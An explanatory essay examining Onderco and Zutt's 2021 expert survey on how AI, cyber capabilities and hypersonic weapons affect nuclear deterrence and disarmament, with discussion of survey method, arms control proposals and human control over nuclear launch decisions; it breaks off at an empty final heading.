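# Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt's expert survey on emerging technologies and nuclear security

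## Why the survey was made and how it was done

*Emerging technology and nuclear security*, by Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt, is a 2021 study of how experts judge the effects of artificial intelligence, cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons on nuclear deterrence and disarmament. Drawing on a survey of 85 experts and interviews with 14 decision-makers, they argue that these technologies destabilise deterrence by raising nuclear risk, but can also create openings for disarmament.

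Onderco was an associate professor of international relations at Erasmus University Rotterdam, and Zutt was a research associate there. Their article appeared in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*. Its title can mislead because they use "nuclear security" to mean deterrence and disarmament, while many specialists use it to mean protection against theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and other malicious acts involving nuclear material or facilities. The second meaning follows the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, which appears in BASIC's *The Emerging Voices of Planetary Security* (2025). Roth (2020) also uses the term this way in *The Risks and Rewards of Emerging Technology in Nuclear Security*, which has a nearly identical title. Even the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of think tanks, lists Onderco and Zutt's article next to texts on the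 physical protection of nuclear sites.

### Deterrence, stability and the three technologies

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In an interview with Erasmus University Rotterdam, Onderco said that during the war in Ukraine it had helped, "at least to a degree", to dissuade Russia from attacking the Baltic countries.

The threat is credible only if the weapons would survive long enough to carry it out. A state has a second-strike capability when it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. A missile submarine hidden at sea provides one, even if the attacker destroys every base at home. Strategists use the term strategic stability when nuclear rivals deter each other and neither has reason to strike first. The usual example is the United States and the Soviet Union, which each had submarines the other could not reliably find. Trinkunas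 and Lin (2026) write that new technology able to paralyse or limit a state's second strike may undermine this stability by creating incentives for pre-emption. The stronger side may think it can win, and the weaker side may fire early for fear of losing its weapons.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict moves towards nuclear use because of actions that weren't meant to have that effect. For example, one side in a conventional war might hack a radar network to protect its aircraft. If the other side also uses that network to detect nuclear attacks, it may mistake the hack for the start of a nuclear strike. Analysts use the term "entanglement" when nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or delivery systems.

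"Emerging technologies" are militarily useful technologies that armed forces do not yet field widely. The label fits rather loosely for cyber capabilities, the means of breaking into or disrupting computer networks, since states had used them for years by 2020. Much of the nuclear interest in AI concerns machine learning, software that finds patterns in large amounts of data and could help to read satellite images or early-warning signals. Hypersonic weapons are manoeuvrable missiles or gliders that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Intercontinental ballistic missiles also reach such speeds, but they follow a fairly predictable arc, whereas a glider can turn in flight to hide its target and evade missile defences. Russia announced in 2019 that it had deployed a hypersonic glider, the Avangard.

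Other analysts include more technologies. Futter (2021), in *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology*, adds missile defence and counterspace capabilities, which are means of attacking satellites. Onderco and Zutt seem not to have asked about space. Their commentaries on the research never mention it, and a report by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) on a talk they gave in Vienna, *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security* (2020), refers to "the three emerging technologies". The omission matters because satellites often serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack on one is a well-known route to inadvertent escalation.

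### The dispute by 2020

Scholars at that point could argue plausibly in both directions, as they did about AI. Jaeck (2021), in *Assessing Challenges and Opportunities in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, summarises a 2018 RAND Corporation report in which Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn sorted opinion into camps. The complacent thought nuclear war was too complex for AI to add much. The alarmists feared that AI would expose weaknesses in existing forces, for instance by finding an enemy's mobile launchers. In their view, the AI would only have to seem to work, because a state that believes its rival can find its launchers may feel pressure to use them early.

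A "subversionist" camp stressed how easily an adversary can fool an AI by corrupting its training data or its later inputs. This vulnerability can be stabilising or destabilising. A state regains trust in its second strike if it is confident that it can fool the enemy's tracking software, but it may conclude that a surprise attack would succeed if it is confident that it can fool the enemy's warning system.

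The literature on disarmament was thinner. Jaeck says that Onderco and Zutt grouped it under proliferation, monitoring and substitution. Monitoring is the hopeful part, since better sensors and software could help inspectors check that states keep their agreements. Substitution is the idea that new weapons might replace nuclear weapons, so that states could give up their nuclear arsenals. Among other things, the survey could test whether experts found that believable.

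The debate continued while the article was awaiting publication. In March 2021, Futter argued that some of the challenges were more marginal and manageable than people sometimes suppose. Kroenig (2021) argued in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* that the answer depends on who holds the technology, and he expected it to reinforce stability in the hands of the United States and its allies. Onderco and Zutt called the anticipated net effect "ambiguous".

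The survey grew out of a disagreement in an advisory group on nuclear arms control and disarmament, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs convenes about three times a year. Onderco is a member. At a meeting around 2019, judging by Onderco's later account, the group could not agree on whether hypersonic weapons make deterrence more or less stable. Onderco proposed to study the question empirically, and the ministry funded the work. Onderco and Zutt's commentaries carry a note that the views in them are not the ministry's.

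Asking more experts was a reasonable next step. There was hardly any record of nuclear crises involving hypersonic weapons, and pooled judgement was well regarded at the time. Axios, in *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), reported that crowd forecasting had repeatedly beaten single experts. Onderco and Zutt put "the wisdom of the crowd" in their subtitle. However, the advisory group had disagreed about how the weapons affect deterrence, and a survey shows only what experts believe about that.

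### Respondents, questions and interviews

Reports of the sample size differ. In September 2020, Onderco and Zutt wrote for the European Leadership Network (2020), a think tank, that they had recently surveyed 400 security experts "from around the world". VCDNP's report on the talk of 6 October 2020 gave the number as 427 nongovernmental experts, and the abstract of the published article gives it as 85.

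Onderco and Zutt most likely sent the questionnaire to 427 people, a number rounded to 400 elsewhere, and received 85 answers. That would be a response rate of 19.9%, but this is an inference, because none of the three accounts includes a response rate. The talk report and the abstract both mention 14 interviews, which supports the view that they describe the same study. Perhaps more than 85 people began the questionnaire and Onderco and Zutt kept only the complete answers. In any case, the published findings are based on 85 experts, so citing the study as a poll of 400 overstates its size by a factor of nearly five.

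Onderco and Zutt's public summaries give few details about how the experts were selected. The respondents worked outside government. Jaeck, who adapted the questionnaire for a follow-up with mostly non-Western experts, describes the original respondents as primarily Western. They could still have come "from around the world" if a minority were non-Western, and Jaeck implies that some were by remarking that the most sceptical respondents on one question came from the United States and Europe. The summaries do not include a breakdown by country or exact fieldwork dates, and the only indication of timing is the word "recently", used in September 2020.

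Jaeck's comparison of the two studies, together with the authors' own reports, allows a partial reconstruction of what Onderco and Zutt asked:

- which of the technologies matters most in the nuclear field (hypersonic weapons came first);
- how each affects the risk of inadvertent escalation;
- whether each could carry out "strategic tasks", the survey's phrase for military effects of the kind people expect from nuclear weapons;
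- whether each could supplant existing weapons in those tasks;
- whether complete nuclear disarmament would follow once leaders believed that emerging technologies had made nuclear weapons obsolete.

It is unclear which weapons the fourth item refers to. In Jaeck's comparison, the technologies replace "conventional arms", but Jaeck's own question was about replacing nuclear weapons, and VCDNP likewise reported that participants did not see the new capabilities as an alternative to nuclear weapons. The question makes more sense if it refers to nuclear weapons.

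Jaeck reports answers to the adapted version in phrases such as "somewhat likely" and "very likely", with some experts neutral. The original may therefore have used a graded scale of likelihood, though Onderco and Zutt do not describe one in their summaries. Respondents also seem to have been able to explain their answers, since Onderco and Zutt reported the reasons given by those who named cyber as the most disruptive technology.

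The study also used 14 interviews with people VCDNP describes as members of policy elites in Europe. In their 2021 Clingendael Spectator article, *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?*, Onderco and Zutt call them "top-level policy-makers" and report their expectations about who would take launch decisions. Interviews can show how officials reason, which tick-box answers may not. However, fourteen people are too few for meaningful percentages, and the group excludes officials from Russia, China and the other nuclear powers beyond Europe. Onderco later said that academic experts held very different opinions from policy officials. If that contrast comes from comparing the survey with the interviews, some of it could reflect geography, or the difference between filling in a form and talking to a researcher.

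### What the method can bear

If 427 people received the questionnaire, 342 did not answer it, and their views may differ from those of the 85 who did. In a hypothetical case where 68 respondents (80%) held some view, the share of the whole group holding it could be anywhere from 16%, if all the non-respondents disagreed, to 96%, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is at all likely, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about why people did not respond. One plausible guess is that people who worry about new technology are keener to fill in a survey about it than those who, like Futter, find some of the worry overdone. The sample would then lean towards alarm. This would distort the ranking of the technologies less than the overall level of concern, because an anxious respondent is probably anxious about all three.

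Even if the 85 respondents had been drawn at random from a large population of experts, chance alone would give a result near 50% a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

The Western tilt is harder to quantify. It could matter because, if stability depends on whose forces have the technology, as Kroenig argues, experts in Washington and Beijing may give opposite answers while agreeing on every technical fact. BASIC (2025) also found direct evidence that nationality can shape such judgements. In its survey on crises in South Asia, Pakistani respondents viewed almost all the technologies much more negatively than Indian respondents or those from outside the region. The answers in Jaeck's follow-up were close to the original ones, which is mildly reassuring, but it had eleven participants, two of them Western.

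Respondents may have had different things in mind when they answered. Jaeck describes the adapted questionnaire as "non-scenario based", meaning that it did not set out a particular crisis for experts to judge. The reported questions suggest that the original did not either. One expert asked about AI and escalation may picture software that sorts satellite photographs, while another may picture a machine with authority to launch, but their answers are counted together. Onderco and Zutt told the Vienna audience that the effects of these technologies depend on context and on how states use them, and a question without a context leaves each expert to supply one. Results based on a scenario may hold only for that scenario, but using one would have shown whether experts disagreed about the technology or about the situation.

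Another problem is that the subtitle appeals to the wisdom of the crowd, which depends on people's errors being largely independent. Crowds do well at guessing the weight of an ox because some people guess too high and others too low, and the errors cancel. Averaging does not remove a mistake that the whole field shares. If each of *n* judges has the same spread of error, and the errors of any two judges have correlation *ρ*, the group's average is only as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. For 85 experts, that is about nine independent judges if the correlation is 0.1, and just over three if it is 0.3. Nobody has measured the correlation among nuclear experts, but it is unlikely to be near zero because they read the same journals and attend the same conferences.

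Some methods of pooling opinion are designed to deal with this. Open Nuclear Network's *Karim Kamel Featured in Watershed* describes the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts give anonymous assessments over several rounds and receive structured feedback between them, which is meant to reduce bias and encourage reflection. Onderco and Zutt's summaries do not mention any such rounds.

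Guesses about an ox's weight can be checked by weighing the ox. Forecasting projects get a similar check by asking whether an event will happen by a set date, so that the organisers can score the forecasts and learn whose judgement to trust. "Do hypersonic weapons destabilise deterrence?" can't be scored this way because no set date will settle it. Even forecasts can be nearly impossible to score when the event is rare. In *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, the group estimate of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe was 5% among nuclear experts and 1% among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting. Decades without a catastrophe would be weak evidence for choosing between these estimates.

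## What the experts answered

Most of the experts thought that all three technologies destabilise nuclear deterrence. They ranked hypersonic weapons as the most disruptive and cyber capabilities second, which presumably left AI third. None of the public accounts of the survey gives percentages for these answers, so the size of the lead for hypersonic weapons is unclear.

In Vienna, Onderco and Zutt reported that the "vast majority" called all three technologies destabilising. That could mean that most respondents said so of all three, or that a large majority said so of each technology separately. If 80% of respondents had called each technology destabilising, anywhere from 40% to 80% could have said so of all three.

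Onderco and Zutt gave two general reasons for the concern. The technologies create major uncertainties, especially where one system has both nuclear and conventional uses, and they make signalling harder in a crisis. Governments signal through moves the other side can see, such as keeping bombers on the ground to show restraint. A hidden intrusion into a computer network can undercut that message without the sender knowing how the other side has read it.

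### Hypersonic weapons and warning time

According to Onderco and Zutt's article for the European Leadership Network, the experts thought the main risk of hypersonic weapons was that they would severely cut the time to receive, interpret and respond to a warning. Intercontinental ballistic missiles are at least as fast, so the difference in warning time comes mainly from height. A ballistic warhead climbs to 1,000 kilometres or more, so a radar near the target can detect it from over 3,000 kilometres away, roughly ten minutes before impact. A glider flying at 50 kilometres stays below the same radar's horizon until it is about 800 kilometres away and, at three kilometres a second, arrives about four and a half minutes later. Satellite detection of the launch gives earlier warning, but it doesn't show where a manoeuvring glider will end up.

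The second problem is that the same missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and one fires six conventional gliders at an airfield near the other's nuclear command bunker. The defender's officers spend the first minute ruling out a radar fault and the next trying to work out the target. The gliders can still turn, so the target could be the airfield or the bunker, and the officers can't tell what the gliders carry. Their leader now has about two minutes to decide. Waiting may mean losing the ability to order retaliation if the warheads are nuclear, but firing back with nuclear weapons would start a nuclear war if they are conventional.

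The strength of the pressure depends on what would survive an attack. A government whose submarines can retaliate without the bunker can wait, while one with a few land-based missiles may feel that it can't. A government may also prepare years in advance. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, list five ways to secure a second strike: building more weapons, hiding them, moving them, hardening their silos, and loosening control over their launch by giving lower commanders authority to fire or letting them fire on weaker evidence. Onderco and Zutt warned that short warning times and unknown warheads could push states towards "dangerous nuclear postures" of this kind, or even towards attacking first.

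Hypersonic weapons arguably did not deserve first place. A second strike deters only if the retaliating missiles can reach their targets, and missile defences threaten that. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, but the United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave. A glider that can evade defences is stabilising because it helps a state keep its second strike. The counterargument is that an arsenal as large as Russia's could overwhelm existing defences anyway, so gliders add little to its security while reducing its rivals' warning time. The argument for gliders is stronger for a state with a small arsenal.

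Academics and officials also differed on this question, which had divided the Dutch advisory group, but Onderco did not say in the Erasmus University Rotterdam interview whether academics or officials were more worried. Onderco and Zutt's commentaries report the interviewees' view of launch decisions separately, but not their other answers, so it is impossible to tell whether the officials agreed with the experts' ranking.

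### Cyber intrusions into shared systems

The experts who put cyber first were thinking mostly of entanglement, especially how interference with a shared early-warning system could lead to inadvertent escalation.

For example, during a border war one state might hack a ground station that receives the other's satellite data, hoping to learn what the enemy knows about its troops. The station also relays alerts of missile launches. The defender's technicians find the intruder's code and see that it can copy data, but that the same access could be used to shut the station down, as a state planning a nuclear first strike would want to do. The defender therefore moves its mobile nuclear launchers out of their bases to make them harder to hit. The first state only wanted to spy, but it now sees the launchers moving and may conclude that its enemy is preparing to fire.

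An intrusion can stay ambiguous for weeks, whereas a missile's warhead is ambiguous only until it lands. The defender can use those weeks to investigate, but also to take several worrying precautions. It may also be unsure whether it has found all of the code.

Jaeck reports that Onderco and Zutt's respondents expected emerging technologies to have a growing impact on inadvertent escalation, with AI having less impact than cyber or hypersonic weapons. Jaeck does not say which of those two came first. An expert could consistently have ranked cyber first on this question and hypersonic weapons first overall, because a hypersonic missile could also make a deliberate first strike more tempting, a danger that a question about inadvertent escalation does not cover.

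### What "most disruptive" measures

When asked to name the most disruptive technology, a respondent might choose the one most likely to cause trouble, the one that would cause the worst trouble, or the one that has been in the news. Onderco and Zutt don't say in their summaries which meaning they intended. Their phrase "most impactful" suggests severity, but the reasons they report are partly about likelihood. They describe both misunderstandings over warheads and cyber interference leading to a nuclear crisis as "easy to imagine", but how easily people can imagine an event is a poor guide to how often it will happen.

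The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In a 2026 survey by APLN, a network of nuclear policy specialists in the Asia-Pacific, hypersonic delivery systems and cyber capabilities aimed at nuclear command and control were each rated negative or very negative by 91% of the 46 respondents. But 52% chose "very negative" for cyber and only 15% did for hypersonic weapons. AI in military decision-making drew fewer negative ratings overall, at 70%, yet 26% chose "very negative". Hypersonic weapons therefore tie for first if one counts all negative ratings, but rank below AI if one counts only the "very negative" ones. The gap between AI and hypersonic weapons on that second measure is about five people, so it is weak evidence that experts see AI as worse.

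The APLN question also named a specific target for cyber operations, which probably made respondents more alarmed. Onderco and Zutt seem to have asked about cyber in general, which also includes stealing emails.

The answers may have favoured hypersonic weapons in 2020 because the experts were familiar with them. Russia had announced the deployment of its Avangard glider the year before, and the United States and China were also working on gliders. CSBA's *Speeding Toward Instability?* describes hypersonic weapons as a frequently cited example of technology that complicates escalation, and experts who keep reading this claim are likely to repeat it. AI was a vaguer prospect for most respondents, who answered before chatbots based on large language models were widely used.

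An expert's ranking may also depend on the period they have in mind. The European Leadership Network's *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability* stresses that these technologies differ in maturity and will affect the nuclear order over different timescales. An expert could reasonably rank a deployed missile as more disruptive than AI over the next five years but less disruptive over the next twenty.

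Ellison and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking about each military mission separately. They asked 25 experts to score five technologies from 1 to 5 for their impact on stability in each mission, and reported the share who gave a 4 or 5. AI can therefore score high for disrupting an enemy's command system and low for a surprise attack. The scores still don't separate the chance of an event from the damage it would do.

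### Rating AI on its own

A more specific objection to the low rating for AI is that AI mostly affects nuclear risk through other systems. Jaeck cites a definition of AI as a general-purpose technology that adds functions to other technologies and does not stand alone. In cyber operations, for instance, it can detect intrusions automatically and help carry out attacks. A respondent who imagines an AI-assisted attack on a radar network may well count the danger under cyber rather than AI.

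Missiles can also depend on AI to find their targets. A hypersonic missile might destroy a mobile launcher, for example, but only if software had located the launcher first. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that AI able to find and continuously track nuclear forces could erode states' confidence that they could retaliate, and so encourage pre-emptive strikes.

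In their Clingendael Spectator article, Onderco and Zutt say that hypersonic weapons cut the time to respond, which drives calls for an AI system that could detect an attack, decide on a response and direct it. Some of the resulting risk comes from the combination of the two technologies. Suppose, for illustration, that hypersonic weapons alone add two points of risk, AI alone adds one, and the two together add six in total. Three of the six points then come from the combination. An expert who attributes those three points to hypersonic weapons will score the weapons 5 and AI 1, while an expert who attributes them to AI will score the weapons 2 and AI 4. The two experts would rank the technologies differently even though they agree about every risk.

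The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (2022) says that modern militaries will almost certainly adopt several emerging technologies at once and integrate them in complex ways.

The objection gives a reason to think that the experts' rating understates AI's effect, but not that AI should rank first. Combining technologies can also reduce risk. If AI helped officers interpret sensor data faster, a leader would regain some of the minutes that a hypersonic missile takes away, and a rating of AI by itself could overstate the harm. Questions about pairs of technologies would have helped, such as how dangerous hypersonic missiles are when the target relies on AI for early warning.

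### Replacing nuclear weapons

Respondents doubted that emerging technologies could carry out strategic tasks and thought them unlikely to become an alternative to nuclear weapons. According to the report on the Vienna talk, they regarded some capabilities, such as cyber, as unsuited to achieving strategic outcomes. They also thought that the new technologies in general could not match nuclear weapons as a deterrent because they are far less destructive.

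A one-tonne glider that hits its target at three kilometres a second releases about as much energy as one tonne of TNT, not counting any explosive it carries. Ellison and colleagues give a range of 250 to 1,000 kilotons for the warhead on China's JL-3 submarine missile. Even the low end of that range is more than 200,000 times the energy of the glider's impact.

Cyber weapons have a different weakness as a deterrent. A government can test a missile in public and still use it later, but if it reveals a vulnerability in an enemy's network, the enemy will try to fix it. The government therefore has to keep its threat vague to be able to carry it out. The victim of a cyberattack may also be able to repair the damage.

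How to interpret the answers depends largely on what "strategic tasks" covers, and the public summaries do not reproduce the survey's definition. Ellison and colleagues use the same phrase for a list that includes disrupting enemy communications, deceiving sensors and hiding one's own forces. Cyber and AI are well suited to several of those tasks but poorly suited to threatening a country with destruction, which seems closer to what Onderco and Zutt's respondents had in mind.

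Some analysts think new conventional weapons could take over more of the role of nuclear weapons. Sauer (2024), in *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, argues that emerging technologies combined with strategic conventional weapons may have a revolutionary effect on the future of nuclear weapons. China's behaviour gives this some support, since Ellison and colleagues note that the country has identified areas where advanced conventional systems might deter an American nuclear attack. But China is also expanding its nuclear arsenal. This fits the view that a state can give conventional weapons some strategic tasks without treating them as a replacement for nuclear weapons, so it does not contradict the respondents' main answer.

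Jaeck says that the respondents most sceptical about replacement came from the United States and Europe. This may have little to do with region, because most of the sample was Western, so most of the strong sceptics would probably have been Western even if experts everywhere held the same views. Comparing the share of sceptics within each region would show whether views differed, but Jaeck doesn't give that comparison.

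### Whether disarmament would follow

The experts also rejected the idea that complete nuclear disarmament would follow if leaders came to believe emerging technologies had made nuclear weapons obsolete. Jaeck infers that nuclear weapons have value beyond deterrence. This is plausible, since governments also want them for status, and Jaeck links India's programme to the country's desire for a leading position in world affairs.

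However, to answer this question, respondents had to accept a premise that most of them had just called unlikely. Some may have answered no because they could not imagine leaders believing it. Others may have thought that a few governments would disarm but that one holdout would prevent complete disarmament. Respondents could answer no for either reason without thinking that countries keep nuclear weapons for prestige.

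It is unclear whether Onderco and Zutt also asked about reliable verification. Jaeck's adapted questionnaire included a question on whether complete disarmament would follow once leaders trusted technology to verify it, but Jaeck's comparison includes the original respondents' answer only on obsolescence. Onderco and Zutt said in Vienna that AI and remote sensing could make verification more robust, and the article's abstract mentions "fresh opportunities for nuclear disarmament". An expert could agree with both statements and still expect no government to disarm completely, because better inspection makes cheating easier to catch but doesn't give anyone a reason to disarm.

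## What the authors concluded about arms control and AI in nuclear command

Onderco and Zutt argued that emerging technologies raise nuclear risk and also create new openings for disarmament, but they said in Vienna that the challenges appeared greater than the benefits. One technology can bring both, since the same image-recognition software could help an inspector find a hidden missile or help a general target it. They argued that governments therefore have to rethink what arms control should limit.

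### Counting weapons and restricting behaviour

In traditional arms control, governments agree on a limit, declare what they have and let the other side check. Hypersonic missiles suit this method because inspectors can count them. Onderco and Zutt wrote for the European Leadership Network that applying it to these missiles is "only" a question of political will.

The Avangard glider supports Onderco and Zutt on the technical point. Russia launches it on an intercontinental ballistic missile, a type of weapon that the New START treaty with the United States already limited, and showed it to American inspectors in 2019. Political will was harder to sustain. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in early 2026. New START was the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association.

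However, numerical limits would do little about the dangers the experts named. A cap of 50 gliders, for example, would limit the damage they could do, but warning times would still be short and it would still be unclear whether a glider carried a nuclear or conventional warhead. Rules about conduct, such as keeping nuclear and conventional versions at separate bases, might help more.

Cyber tools and AI can't be usefully counted. A government can easily copy malicious code, so an inspector who finds one copy can't tell how many others exist. AI software that analyses satellite images for a farm ministry may need little change to do the same for an army. Onderco and Zutt add that cyberspace is decentralised and has many kinds of actors, so agreements between states would not cover some of them.

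Onderco and Zutt want future agreements to restrict certain behaviour. For example, a state could keep its hacking tools but promise not to use them against another state's early-warning network. They think cyber and AI are best handled through informal arrangements, including talks between governments and other parties about acceptable uses in the nuclear field. They also favour confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps, such as notifications and hotlines, that lower mistrust without limiting weapons.

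Their example comes from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 member states, including the United States and Russia. Its members adopted voluntary measures in 2013 and 2016 to reduce the risk of conflict arising from cyber activity. They agreed to name contact points, share information about threats and consult one another over incidents. A government that finds foreign code in its warning system can then call a contact before it moves its missile launchers. Onderco and Zutt said it would be crucial to extend such regional efforts worldwide. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states, including China, are outside the OSCE.

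They also hoped to bring emerging technologies into discussions under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which commits its members to pursue disarmament. Williams (2020), in *Remaining relevant*, warned that the treaty would become irrelevant if its members ignored these technologies, but found members reluctant to discuss non-nuclear weapons in that forum. Later work gives more support to the idea of managing behaviour. Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies without limiting their development, and Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, turns to such measures because global talks on military AI are deadlocked.

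The proposal's main weakness is that promises about behaviour are hard to verify. A state that finds an intruder in its network may not be able to prove who sent it. A promise to keep AI out of launch decisions is even harder to check, since governments guard their command systems closely and a software update could change a system the day after an inspection. Hotlines and notifications largely avoid this problem because each side can see whether the other responds. They also require much less of governments than a ban on hacking does.

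### Verification and political will

The optimistic part of the thesis is based largely on using AI and remote sensing (observing sites from satellites or aircraft) to verify arms control agreements. Software can compare thousands of images and flag a new tunnel or an unusual convoy near a missile base, so an inspectorate with few analysts could watch far more places.

People would still need to check the software's results. Suppose it scans 10,000 sites, of which ten contain hidden missiles. If it flags 90% of those ten and 1% of the rest, it will produce nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Narrowing 10,000 sites to about 109 is a great help, but an accusation based on any single alert would probably be wrong. Satellites also can't see inside a storage bunker, so checking that a state has dismantled its warheads would still require access on the ground.

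Better monitoring can also undermine stability. A country that relies on mobile launchers for its second strike might refuse a system that tracks them continuously, because a rival could use the data to attack them. Inspectors could reduce the danger by looking at a few randomly chosen sites, or by releasing images after a delay.

A more basic objection is that disarmament lacks political will, and technology can't supply it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Russia denied. Detecting the suspected violation did not save the treaty, which collapsed in 2019. New technologies may even weaken the will to disarm because, as Sauer notes, they can give governments extra reasons to keep nuclear weapons as a defence against them.

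Verification matters most where governments would accept cuts but fear that their rivals would cheat. Onderco and Zutt's claim about new opportunities is therefore plausible for limited reductions between states that already want them, but weak for complete disarmament.

The survey also supports the thesis's claims about risk more directly than its proposals. The respondents' answers are direct evidence of expert opinion about risk, but Onderco and Zutt's summaries report no answers that endorse limits on behaviour or the use of AI for verification. The report on their Vienna talk presents both as the speakers' own suggestions. The interviews may have influenced these suggestions, but the argument for them is based on reasoning about what inspectors can count and see.

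### Humans and machines in nuclear command

In a January 2021 essay for Clingendael Spectator, Onderco and Zutt discussed AI in nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support decisions and transmit launch orders. The policymakers they had interviewed expected that humans would always make launch decisions. Onderco and Zutt replied that this view assumes that humans will exercise good judgement.

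Onderco and Zutt also took the dangers of automation seriously. Their examples include Perimetr, a Russian retaliation system that Moscow said in 2011 it had reactivated, and Poseidon, a nuclear-capable underwater drone meant to carry out its orders autonomously. Russia insists that a human always controls both. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), the Soviet version of Perimetr, once switched on, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker, who made the final decision.

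Because of the shorter warning times, the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States consider an automated response system based on AI. If retaliation were certain, a rival would have less to gain from striking first.

However, Onderco and Zutt report that machines can fail, that adversaries can manipulate them, and that they can't judge intent or question an order as a person can. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system signalled an American nuclear strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on.

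Onderco and Zutt argue against relying on humans alone because people are not always averse to risk. Behavioural research has found that people facing a loss often gamble to avoid it. Suppose a leader believes the country will certainly lose 40 of its 100 missiles if it waits, but has an even chance of losing none or all of them if it attacks first. Attacking first would lose more missiles on average, 50 rather than 40, but a leader desperate to avoid any loss may choose it. Attitudes to risk also vary between countries. Onderco and Zutt cite James Johnson's suggestion that autocratic nuclear states such as China, which have centralised command and worry about whether their weapons would survive an attack, tend towards riskier automation.

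Onderco and Zutt conclude that humans and AI should address each other's biases, with well-functioning AI advising people by giving them better information faster. This is sensible, but the benefit depends on people checking the advice independently. If software wrongly reported an attack in one of every 100 ambiguous readings, and an officer who examined the evidence accepted one in ten of those false reports, together they would be wrong in one reading out of 1,000. If automation bias led the officer to accept nine in ten, they would be wrong in nine out of 1,000, hardly better than the software's ten.

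Software can also reproduce the biases it is supposed to correct. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased assessments contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983.

An adviser would also do little about a leader's appetite for risk. Better information can correct a false belief about an incoming missile, but a leader who knows the odds may still take the risk. Other people with the authority to refuse an order would be a more direct safeguard.

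### Why a state might automate its threats

The interviewed policymakers' expectation also does not account for one reason a state might deliberately give up human control. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, since carrying it out invites retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. A machine programmed to launch could similarly make a nuclear threat more believable, because it does not take retaliation into account.

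They tested this on two samples of the British public and 117 members of the UK Parliament. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They first read an ambiguous threat, then an explicit nuclear one in which either humans stayed in control or an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public saw one of these two versions, while the MPs saw both in random order.

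The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the human-controlled one.

| Sample | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | Support for defying it | Expected risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
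| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Participants in the 2023 version were told that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line from the later studies, making those studies a harder test. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% under either explicit threat, but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about how a machine would behave, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

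This is modest evidence that automation could help a state coerce others. The scenario also removed a major obstacle by telling participants that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that, for much the same reason it would struggle to prove a human was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend such systems and suggest international agreements to limit them.

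### Pledges of human control

Several nuclear powers have since made the kind of informal commitment that Onderco and Zutt favoured. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom have a broader policy that requires human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" matters because a person could make the final decision based on a warning that only software had assessed.

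These pledges still allow many uses of AI. In March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help analyse large streams of data.

Attempts at a wider commitment have divided states with nuclear weapons from those without them. In its 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out autonomous decisions to use the weapons. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted against, and Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-armed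 state supported it.

Three of those opponents had already promised some form of human control. They evidently find it easier to accept human control over their own launch decisions than to let the General Assembly set terms for the whole command system. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted their conference.

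### Onderco's later work on military AI

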